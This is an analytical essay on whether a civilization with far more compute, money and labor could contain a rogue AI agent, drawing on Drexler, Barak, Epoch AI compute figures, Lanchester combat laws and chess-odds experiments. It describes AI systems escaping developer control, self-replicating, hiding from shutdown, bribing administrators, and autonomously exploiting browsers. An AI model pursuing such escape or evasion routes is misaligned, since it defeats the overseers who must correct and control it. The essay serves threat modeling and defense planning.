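# Resource superiority, redundancy and cost-exchange ratios in defense against a rogue AI agent

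## The argument that a well-resourced civilization would outlast a rogue AI agent

A rogue agent is an AI system that pursues its own goals outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. One could arise without anyone intending it. For example, developers might train a system whose aims differ from the ones they meant it to have, and the system might then copy itself to computers they do not control. Many writers on AI safety fear that a rogue agent much more capable than people could seize power and keep it.

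Some writers think a rogue AI agent would lose. They grant that one may appear and may be brilliant, but point out that the rest of the world would have far more of nearly everything, including compute (the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems), money, labor, equipment and spare systems. If this resource superiority is enough, then safety depends on keeping most of the world's resources on the defenders' side and using them sensibly, which is much easier than making every AI system in the world behave well.

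### Drexler's case

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from the idea of an AI service, a system built to do a bounded task for a user, as opposed to an agent with open-ended goals. His standard example is machine translation. A translation system could become better than any human translator, with deep knowledge of history and science, and still do nothing except translate the next text.

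Drexler expects services of this kind to reach superhuman level before anyone builds a dangerous superhuman agent. Developers already automate parts of their own research, which mostly produces products for particular tasks. Carried far enough, this process would produce superhuman services for almost every task, including developing new services. Society could then use some of these services to build defenses before it faced a superhuman enemy, a period Drexler calls "unopposed preparation". Defenders could devote as many resources as they liked to this work, and he thinks the resources available could be enormous.

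Drexler proposes four steps. The first is a design competition, fought in simulation, between a red team that invents attacks and a blue team that invents defenses. Both use superhuman AI. The organizers give the attackers better technology than a real attacker is likely to have, but they also give the defenders as large an advantage in quantity as they like. The competition goes on until the blue team has found the conditions under which defenses block every attack by a good margin. Drexler says that a thorough search would need something close to "technological completion", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a state in which every important technology that can be developed has been. The technologies would only have to be designed, not built, but that is still a great deal of work.

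The defenders then build the winning designs before any attacker exists. They give these systems more physical equipment and compute than they seemed to need in the competition.

The third step is surveillance. Defenders collect enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the dangerous capabilities of anyone they have reason to distrust. For a rogue agent, they need to know roughly how many factories, laboratories and machines it could be running, but not what it intends.

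The last element is physical security measures that stop a threat before it matures. Drexler admits that crude measures might involve strong interventions or tight limits on the physical resources actors may hold, but he presumes that well-designed ones could be milder.

This scheme does not require a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making a powerful agent want what people want. The security services carry out policies and need no grand goal of their own. Drexler offers the scheme partly as an alternative to a plan common in earlier writing, in which a single benevolent AI takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He thinks nobody could define those values in a way that people would generally accept, and that powerful states would try to stop the takeover.

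### Supercapability and superpower

Drexler distinguishes supercapabilities from superpowers to answer the objection that a superhuman agent would outthink these defenses. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards, such as writing software or planning a campaign far better than any human can, while a superpower is an ability far beyond everyone else's combined. The term "superpower" comes from Bostrom, who listed six areas where such an edge would matter: intelligence amplification, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. By his definition, at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

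Superintelligence brings supercapabilities more or less automatically, but it brings superpowers only if nobody else has comparable abilities. An agent that can find a flaw in any ordinary program has a superpower in a world of human programmers. If defenders have long been running equally good flaw-finders on their own software, the same ability is only a supercapability, because few flaws are left to exploit. Drexler also expects the world's total AI capacity to far exceed that of any single system, since developers can train and run many copies and variants of whatever design the rogue agent uses.

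In the heading of his argument, he claims only that unaligned superintelligent agents "need not" threaten world stability, and he limits the claim to a well-prepared world. He calls the analysis an abstract sketch and says that it raises more questions than it can explore. He leaves open who would write and enforce the security policies, what constitutional order they would entrench, and how powerful and cautious governments would come to see such a system as in their interest. Elsewhere in the report, he allows that fast progress built on proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competitors, which is the situation in which a supercapability becomes a superpower.

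The period of unopposed preparation looks like the weakest part of the argument. Drexler argues that superhuman services can come before dangerous agents, but he does not show that they will come long before, and he lists help in building dangerous agents among the risks of these services. Someone with access to good planning and software services might connect them and have an agent within weeks.

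The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak shares Drexler's conclusion but doubts that there will be such a period. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicts no clear gap between the arrival of expert-level AI researchers and the wide deployment of powerful agents. He therefore wants developers to devote a fixed share of compute to safety at all times, instead of counting on a quiet interval to do the safety work first.

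### Six premises

Barak reaches Drexler's conclusion with a shorter argument. North Korea has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With that arsenal it might have ruled the world of two centuries ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak concludes that what an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. He then treats intelligence as an amount of compute that people can use for attack, defense or ordinary business, though he admits this is somewhat oversimplified. He argues that order holds as long as defense has far more compute than attack, much as police and armies now have far more resources than criminals and terrorists.

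Both versions lean on assumptions that are easy to miss. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises.

1. Size: defenders hold far more resources than the rogue agent, and it cannot close the gap.
2. Quality: the defenders' AI is about as capable as the rogue agent.
3. Conversion: extra resources buy extra security at a price defenders can bear.
4. Timing: the resources are in place before the agent does decisive harm.
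5. Survival: society can absorb the attacks that get through.
6. Endurance: defenders keep going for as long as the threat lasts, and do not wreck themselves in the process.

Some arithmetic shows how the first four work together. Let *D* be everything the defenders own and *R* everything the rogue agent controls, in the same units. Let *f* be the fraction of *D* that is already working on defense when the attack comes. Let *q* be the number of units of defending compute it takes to match one unit of the agent's, and *c* the amount defenders must spend, at equal skill, to offset one unit spent on attack. Defenders keep up if

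*f* × *D* ≥ *q* × *c* × *R*

Suppose defenders own 99 units and the agent owns 1, and 5% of the defenders' resources are ready, giving them 4.95 units to fight with. If skill is equal (*q* = 1) and defense takes three times as many resources as attack (*c* = 3), the defenders need 3 units, so they hold. If the agent gets twice as much out of each unit of compute, they need 6 and lose. The formula is crude because it treats the whole struggle as one calculation, but it shows that the 99-to-1 ratio alone determines very little about the outcome.

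Any one of the six premises can fail even if the other five hold. Size can fail if the rogue agent grows quickly. An agent that starts with 1% of the world's compute and doubles its share every month, by theft or by trade, holds more than half in the sixth month, even if the defenders were ahead when compute was last measured. Reversing Barak's own example shows how Quality can fail. The world of two centuries ago had far more people and land than North Korea has now, but they would have been of little use against nuclear weapons.

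A rogue AI agent can outlast a richer defender if its attacks cost far more to stop than to launch. If each attack costs $1,000 to launch and $1 million to stop, for example, a defender with a hundred times the agent's money runs out first.

Resources can exist without being ready in time to help. For example, a country that can vaccinate its whole population within a year gets little from that ability if the disease spreads across the country in two months.

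The formula leaves out the last two premises, Survival and Endurance. Defenders might stop 999 attacks in a thousand, but Survival would still fail if the remaining one destroyed the large transformers of the power grid, on which water, fuel and hospitals depend. Endurance can fail through the defenders' own acts. If an agent were hiding on a few thousand servers and governments shut down every large data center to get rid of it, payments and freight would stop, and the shutdown would do more damage than the agent had done.

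Barak gives reasons for optimism about several of these. He says intelligence may help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more. Very large attacks may require disproportionately more resources, because killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones. And if aligned systems dominate, they should discover each dangerous technology first and have time to prepare.

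A reader replying beneath *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* disputed that last step. The reader argued that superhuman AI might compress a century of technical progress into about five years, and that defenders would need an answer to every lethal invention that resulted, each by its own short deadline. With ten such inventions and an independent 95% chance of coping with each, the chance of coping with all ten is about 60%. Barak replied that he does not promise a good outcome, and that he has in mind complete dominance, closer to the United States against North Korea than to the United States against Russia. The argument as he defends it therefore requires defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in resources, not just a majority.

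### The later restatement and an early criticism

Drexler restated his view with a different emphasis in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, a December 2024 essay mainly about rivalry between great powers armed with AI. A note to the essay contains his clearest version of the resource argument. He observes that when people ask whether a technology favors defense, they assume both sides will deploy on about the same scale. He thinks they need not, because "massive asymmetries will become feasible". On this view, defense can cost more than attack, unit for unit, and still win because there is so much more of it. In the terms of the formula, Drexler accepts an unfavorable *c* and relies on an enormous *f* × *D*.

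His timetable has also changed. In 2019 he wanted the defenses in place before the threat appeared. In the 2024 essay, and again in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on twenty-seven of his essays, he describes governments that go on competing for now while analysts quietly prepare plans. Large-scale deployment comes later, when mounting danger forces a change of policy. He expects that AI would by then have made design and production so fast that the shift might take years instead of decades, or months in some scenarios. This sequence is easier to imagine politically, but it depends much more on Timing, since only the plans, not the hardware, would exist in advance.

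The retrospective keeps the older idea that intelligence is a resource and that no task, however large, requires a free-running agent. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, made an early criticism of that idea in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted that individual services may well be bounded, but argued that something has to combine them, and that a system able to do this for arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and the freedom to follow a plan for as long as it takes. If such a system had goals, it could use the services under it to pursue them. Humans could combine the services instead, but Ngo expected competition to push them out wherever they slowed things down.

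Ngo was writing about services in general, but defense seems to be the hard case because the work of protecting a civilization never ends. Somebody has to keep deciding which threats to look for and where to move resources, against an opponent that adapts. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related doubt in a 2019 *Book Review* of Drexler's report. He argued that planning a defense against nuclear attack requires something like general common sense, because there are few past cases to learn from. Drexler holds that a system with such broad knowledge can still be a service, but Alexander was not sure. If Drexler is wrong, lasting protection needs agent-like systems, and the defenders must trust those systems not to go rogue themselves.

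Drexler's answer is to split the job up, as large institutions do. Several AI systems propose competing plans, others criticize them, people choose with AI advice, and specialized systems carry out limited tasks while monitors watch. Ngo had anticipated this reply and thought the real dispute was whether such a divided system could compete with a unified agent. Resource superiority helps Drexler's case, because an inefficient structure only raises *q*, and a defender with a large enough lead can tolerate a good deal of inefficiency. But Ngo also expected unified agents to improve themselves faster and eventually overtake systems of services. If he is right, the defenders' lead shrinks every year, and they have to find the next agent while it is still small.

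## How large the resource gap is and whether a rogue agent could close it

Drexler and Barak both start from the Size premise, that defenders hold far more resources than a rogue agent and that the agent cannot catch up. Figures for compute, money and skilled labor can settle the first claim fairly well. The second is a forecast, and whether it holds depends on how many resources the agent starts with and how fast they grow.

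### Compute, money and labor in 2026

Compute is the easiest of the three to count. The research group Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million of those were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI found that Google owned about a quarter of the total, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%.

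The labs that train the most capable models use much less than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together they were using about 6.1 million, or 38% of the computing capacity then running. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The ownership estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China.

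Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing the world's compute with that of a newly escaped agent. A rogue agent that began with one hundred-thousandth of the world's running compute would have 160 H100-equivalents, which would fit in twenty ordinary AI servers and use about as much electricity as 140 American homes. Even if Epoch AI's world total were wrong by a factor of two, the rest of the world would have at least 50,000 times as much compute as the agent.

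The gap in money is similar. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

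OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of what an agent would have to pay for compute. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, as its capacity rose from about 0.4 million H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If its capacity averaged 1 million, each H100-equivalent cost about $16,000 for the year. At that price, the agent would need about $2.5 million a year to rent its 160 H100-equivalents, and $2.5 billion to rent 1% of the world's compute.

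Whether an AI agent could earn such sums is much less certain. In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, saw no decisive barrier to agents supporting themselves and multiplying. Agents have been less impressive in tests. In one described by the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026), testers gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. In another experiment, the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

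Neither result is safe to rely on for long. Both date from the first half of 2026, and in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on an index of general AI capability, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An agent that steals would also need less commercial judgment than one that runs a shop.

Labor is the hardest resource to quantify, but an AI agent's labor depends mostly on its compute, because its workforce consists of copies of itself. If OpenAI and the agent ran the same model, OpenAI could run about 11,000 copies for each of the agent's. A count of chips may even understate the difference. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agent with old chips would therefore get less work out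 of each H100-equivalent than a lab that buys the latest ones. Until robots can take over, people also do all the work of building, powering and repairing the machines. An agent without its own robots depends on human technicians, many of whom don't know what the machines are running.

### How fast the agent would have to grow

An agent with one hundred-thousandth of the world's compute must increase its share a thousandfold to reach 1%, which takes about ten doublings. If its share doubles every three months, the agent gets there in about 30 months.

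Doubling a share of the world's AI compute is harder than doubling a number of chips, because everyone else is buying chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, an agent that held one hundred-thousandth of the stock would have to triple its own compute every year just to keep that share. To double its share every three months, it would need 16 times the share and 48 times the compute after a year.

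If the world stock kept tripling, 1% of it after 30 months would be about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even if chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective every year, renting that much compute would cost around $20 billion a year.

The table shows how long the same thousandfold gain takes at other rates.

| Growth of the agent's compute | Growth of the world's compute | Time from 0.001% to 1% |
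|---|---|---|
| 48 times a year | 3 times a year | 2.5 years |
| 10 times a year | 3 times a year | 5.7 years |
| 4 times a year | 3 times a year | 24 years |
| 3 times a year | 3 times a year | never |
| 4 times a year | none | 5 years |

OpenAI had billions of dollars and suppliers eager to sell to it, and its compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, faster than any company of its size had ever grown. It then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace equal to about 80-fold a year, though Epoch AI thought it almost certainly could not last. Growth at a rate of 48 times a year therefore has precedent over a few months, but sustaining it for two and a half years as an outlaw would be new.

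The world's stock may also grow more slowly in future, which would help the agent. Bogaart and colleagues reported that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

A constant growth rate is unrealistic. Going from 160 chips to 320 costs a few million dollars, while the last doubling before 1% requires more than a million additional H100-equivalents. The agent would probably grow quickly at first and then slow down. Because it starts from a tiny base, its growth can look alarming in the early months even if it never achieves a thousandfold gain.

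The agent's starting point matters more than its growth rate. An agent that gained control of all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would start with about 11% of the world's total, rather than 0.001%, and would need a little over two doublings to reach half. Compute is also becoming more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and hold about 80% within five years. If either company then lost control of its systems, the defenders would lose a large part of their own resources to the agent. The defenders' size advantage therefore depends on the big labs and cloud companies staying on their side.

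Lab security therefore matters a great deal to this premise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### What would slow it down

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated how much importance to give autonomous replication, which is an AI system's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Skeptics said that to remain relevant, self-replicating agents would have to improve as fast as the leading labs while using a tiny fraction of the chips. They also said that running more copies would make the agents easier to detect and shut down.

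The other side accepted most of this but argued only that small, scattered groups of agents with roughly human ability might be very difficult to eliminate, as insurgencies have been, even if they never held 5% of the world's processors. It did not claim that such agents could take over, and it expected their position to worsen because manufacturers and governments would handle each new generation of chips with more care.

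Both sides could be right. Suppose the agent would double its share of compute every three months if nobody interfered, but defenders find and shut down a quarter of its compute in each three-month period. Its share still grows by half each period, and it reaches 1% in 51 months instead of 30. If defenders remove half, the agent stops growing but survives, and they have to keep removing half each period for as long as they want to contain it. Size requires only that the agent stay small, so whether defenders would keep up the effort for years falls under Endurance.

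The defenders' share of successes should improve as the agent grows, because large amounts of compute are difficult to overlook. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database built from satellite images and permits. In September 2026, it covered 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. One percent of the world's AI compute running at the end of 2025 would have used as much power as about 140,000 American homes. An agent could spread its holdings over many places, but it would then depend on many separate suppliers, any of whom might notice something wrong. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few decisions could put most of it out of the agent's reach.

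This favors the skeptics on growth if AI development continues at full speed. Their opponents had a better point about a world that tries to slow down, because a rogue agent would not be party to an agreement between governments and labs to stop expanding once the danger had become obvious. In the last row of the table, an agent that quadruples its compute each year needs 24 years to reach 1% of the world's stock if that stock triples annually, but only five years if it stays constant.

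The skeptics replied that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also restrict the rogue agents. One of their opponents agreed that this would reduce the danger, but thought that cutting off the agents completely might be harder than slowing the labs, which need human employees and are easier to track. He roughly guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. His underlying point seems right, because resource superiority comes partly from the race between developers. A policy that ends the race, even for good reasons, gives up some of that superiority unless it also restrains the agent.

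### What better algorithms do to the gap

An AI system's capability depends on more than chips, because researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, performance that takes 600 units of training compute today would take 100 units in a year and about 17 in two years.

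Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent gains in model capabilities have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the most capable models at the time.

An agent of the starting size, with 160 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, would need about 25 years to perform 10^26 operations. An owner of 160,000 H100s could do it in nine days. So the agent might be able to run a stolen frontier model but could not train a new one from scratch. Two years of sixfold annual gains would cut its 25 years to about eight months, if it learned of the improvements.

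New methods can widen or narrow the gap, depending on who has them. If a lab keeps them secret, each of its chips does more useful work than each of the agent's, so the gap in effective compute is larger than the gap in chips. If the methods spread to everyone, the ratio does not change. If the agent alone made a major discovery, it could gain effective compute without obtaining any hardware, and nobody watching chip sales or power use would detect it.

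The labs are more likely to make such discoveries because research uses a great deal of compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments, not for the final training of its models. An agent with 160 chips can try far fewer ideas, but it does not have to discover everything itself. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the agent can get much of the recent progress from each release.

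### Having less and needing less

All of these comparisons concern the resources each side holds. The amount an agent needs to do great harm, *H*, is a separate quantity and could be small even when the gap between the two sides is huge. An agent with resources *R* is dangerous once *R* reaches *H*, whether the defenders have a hundred or a million times as much. The defenders' resources help only if they use them to raise *H* or keep *R* down.

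Some attacks cost very little, as in a test described by Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's researchers ran GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, in an isolated test environment. Without human input, it broke into six recent versions of Firefox, a browser used by more than 200 million people, for about $1,000 each. Each success cost about a billionth of what the world is spending on AI chips and data centers in a year.

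Breaking into a browser is much easier than overthrowing a civilization, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Barak may also be right that very large attacks require disproportionately more resources than small ones. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent with far too little money to compete with a lab could still afford to commit serious crimes.

Better algorithms can lower *H* even while the gap in holdings grows. Suppose an agent never gets more than its original 160 H100-equivalents, and a harmful task currently needs a hundred times that much compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the agent has access to the improvements, it will have enough compute for the task in about 31 months. If the world's stock also triples every year, the agent's share of it will by then have fallen to about a seventeenth of what it was, so the defenders would look safer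 by the usual measure even though the task had come within the agent's reach. A task that also requires laboratories, vehicles or human accomplices would stay out of reach for longer, since better algorithms do not supply those directly.

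## How far superior skill can make up for fewer resources

Counts of chips and dollars don't measure how well each side uses them. The Quality premise accounts for this by assuming that the defenders' AI is about as capable as the rogue agent. If it is less capable, the defenders need to know how large an advantage in resources makes up for a given shortfall in skill.

### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed two such rates during the First World War, with air combat in mind. Niall MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005) derives both and discusses when they hold.

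Suppose *D* defending units fight *R* units belonging to the agent. When a defending unit is fighting, it destroys *u* enemy units an hour, and each of the agent's units destroys *v*. In hand-to-hand combat a soldier can fight only one opponent at a time, so any extra soldiers have to wait their turn. If *k* duels are going on, the defenders lose *v* × *k* units an hour and the agent loses *u* × *k*. The ratio of losses is the same however many soldiers are waiting, so this quantity never changes during the battle:

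*u* × *D* − *v* × *R*

Under Lanchester's linear law, a side's strength is its number of units multiplied by the effectiveness of each unit. If the defender's strength is greater than the agent's at the start, the agent runs out of units first. A side facing 100 times its own numbers therefore needs units 100 times as effective to match its opponent.

With guns, every unit can shoot at once. The defenders now lose *v* × *R* units an hour and the agent loses *u* × *D*. When a number shrinks slightly, its square shrinks by about twice the number times the loss. So *u* × *D*² falls by 2 × *u* × *D* × *v* × *R* an hour, and *v* × *R*² falls by exactly the same amount. The quantity that never changes is therefore:

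*u* × *D*² − *v* × *R*²

Under Lanchester's square law, a side outnumbered 100 to 1 needs units 10,000 times as effective to match its opponent. Numbers count for more than the effectiveness of each unit because each extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target.

In the formula for the first four premises, *q* is the number of units of defending compute needed to match one unit of the agent's. If the agent is 100 times as effective per unit, *q* is 100 under the linear law but only 10 under the square law.

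The larger side benefits from the square law only if its units fight together. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many units and the other has units three times as effective. The larger army wins, because two squared is more than three. But if the smaller army can fight the two halves one after the other, it wins with 58% of its units left. A rogue agent that faced 100 separate companies and governments in turn, each as large as itself, would need to be 100 times as effective as they are, rather than the 10,000 times it would need if they fought together. The world's compute has many owners, so defenders are vulnerable to an agent that could fight them one at a time.

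Both laws also assume that the two sides can find each other, and hiding changes the result a great deal. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed version, the ambush model, in which one side aims its fire and the other can only shoot into the area where it thinks the enemy is. Suppose 100 hidden units fight 10,000 units of equal skill, every aimed shot hits, and a random shot has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting any particular hidden unit. Under the model's equations, the hidden force destroys all 10,000 and loses only half its own units. If the larger force could see its targets, it would win with almost no losses.

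Neither law covers deception, which might lead defenders to attack each other or trust the wrong system. They also don't cover a single decisive blow, because they assume that losses build up gradually. Both laws fit real battles poorly. MacKay reports that researchers got widely varying results when they fitted more flexible equations to battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes. One analysis of a range of battles implies that a side outnumbered 100 to 1 would need to be only about 25 times as effective, which is less than either law requires. The laws help show what the value of a numerical lead depends on, but they can't reliably predict how much skill would offset it.

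### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides measurements of how far skill can make up for fewer resources. A stronger player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece, and ratings measure the difference in skill. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, International Masters usually have ratings of about 2400 and grandmasters 2500 or more.

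In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested the idea that superior intelligence always wins. The blogger played the chess engine Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. Titotal's estimated rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, which implied a one-in-1.3-million chance of titotal winning an even game. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading off pieces until the extra queen decided the game. The two split four games when Stockfish was missing both bishops. When it was missing a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. With only a knight missing, titotal never won.

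*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and several commenters there objected to the choice of engine. They pointed out that Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it avoids setting traps that a perfect player would see through, even against someone who would fall for them.

Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, describes the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Leela played hundreds of thousands of games, a piece down, against networks that imitate human players, and so learned which mistakes people tend to make. After a further change, described in *Search-contempt* (2025), Leela no longer rejected a trick just because a perfect opponent would refute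 it. This added about 150 rating points against humans.

The table gives some of Leela's results. "3 min + 2 s" means the human had three minutes for the whole game, plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela plays without | Human opponent | Time for the human | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, elite grandmaster, March 2024 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3 of 10 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, December 2024 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
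| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster rated 2473, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 of 9 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714, 2025 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 17 players, average 2166, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |
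| Queen | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess, 2024–25 | 1 min | 363 of 446 |
| Queen | Levy Rozman, International Master, 2025 | 5 min + 3 s | 2 of 5 |
| Queen, but the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster rated over 2700 at fast chess, 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Navara played a strong general-purpose version of Leela, while Liang played one trained for odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the specialized version also beat Lenderman easily in slower games. These matches were short, but they suggest that an engine's general playing strength is a poor guide to how well it plays with fewer pieces. So does titotal's win over Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human at the time.

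Time to think matters at least as much. Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Benjamin narrowly won his slow match, and that Caruana, a much stronger player, lost badly in fast games the day after it ended. Kaufman also compared fast and slow games at rook odds in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela performed like a player rated 2909 when humans had three minutes and like one rated 2321 when they had ninety, though it moved quickly in the slow games too. Everyone who beat it in the ninety-minute games, which had prize money at stake, played with at least 97% accuracy as measured by Stockfish.

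When the chess engine Leela plays without its queen, most strong players have a real chance if they have a few minutes on the clock. Rozman won his short match (Kaufman, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, 2025). In very fast chess, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, only drew a match at queen odds, and he lost matches at knight and rook odds (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games at queen-for-knight odds, and several grandmasters failed before Xiong won (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

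These results allow a rough estimate of how many rating points a pawn is worth. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated the Lichess rating a human needed to break even in games of five minutes plus three seconds a move. It was 3200 if the opponent started without a knight, 3050 without a rook and 2550 without a queen. He values those pieces at about 3, 4 and 8 pawns at the start of a game. Going from knight to queen odds therefore gives the human about five more pawns' worth of material and lowers the rating needed by 650 points, or 130 points a pawn. When both sides start with equal material, a player rated 130 points higher can expect to score about two-thirds of the available points.

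That rate applies only to strong players. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts the value of an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for an International Master but perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. A resource advantage is worth more to someone who knows how to use it, so governments with plenty of compute but little idea what to do with it would benefit relatively little.

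The online records probably make Leela look somewhat better than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who win regularly stop playing while those who lose keep trying, and that Leela's quick moves tempt humans to hurry. Leela also loses at larger handicaps. One reader of that post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, won within about ten attempts when Leela started without both knights and both bishops.

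### What chess leaves out

By the usual piece values, a chess player missing a queen has 30 points of material against 39. A rogue agent with one hundred-thousandth of the world's compute would be at a far greater disadvantage, so the chess comparison greatly understates the agent's disadvantage on this measure. Within chess, titotal's conclusion that some material advantage is too large for any intelligence to overcome seems sound.

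A rogue agent has options that a chess player lacks. Chess players both see the whole board, but an agent could hide until it was ready. It could also recruit defenders, for example by bribing a system administrator. Recruiting a group of defenders narrows the gap by twice the group's size, because the defenders lose what the agent gains. Chess players also know every legal move in advance, whereas neither side in a real conflict would have a complete list of the weapons or software flaws that the other might discover. Several LessWrong readers thought these differences made the chess experiment nearly worthless, because a clever but weak agent would avoid an open fight and start by hiding, finding allies and collecting resources.

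The defenders, too, have options that chess players lack. Thousands of them could act at once without taking turns, and they could cut off power to a data center instead of outwitting the software inside. They would also have AI of their own, whereas Leela's human opponents had to play unaided. With Stockfish choosing their moves, even modest players would win nearly every game at knight odds, because Leela depends on errors that a strong engine rarely makes. This is close to Drexler's distinction between a supercapability and a superpower. The odds games mostly measure what happens when the Quality premise fails. They suggest that people without comparable AI could lose a large advantage, especially if they had to react quickly.

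### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. Training a large AI system costs much more than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that the first system able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computers used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each one. If they all worked together against humanity, he thinks they could find property where they were safe from shutdown and then build enough military power to win.

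In Karnofsky's argument, the danger comes from the number of AI copies, each only about as good as a skilled person. So he agrees with Drexler and Barak that the side with far more resources should win, but he expects the AI systems to be that side.

The outcome depends mainly on how many AI systems would join the rogue side. Karnofsky rejects the argument that rival companies' AIs would balance each other, because he imagines systems across the world that have different goals from humans and cooperate with one another. If only one company's systems went rogue, his reasoning would favor the defenders. If an agent took all of OpenAI's compute, about 11% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and everyone ran equally efficient systems, loyal copies would outnumber rogue ones by about eight to one.

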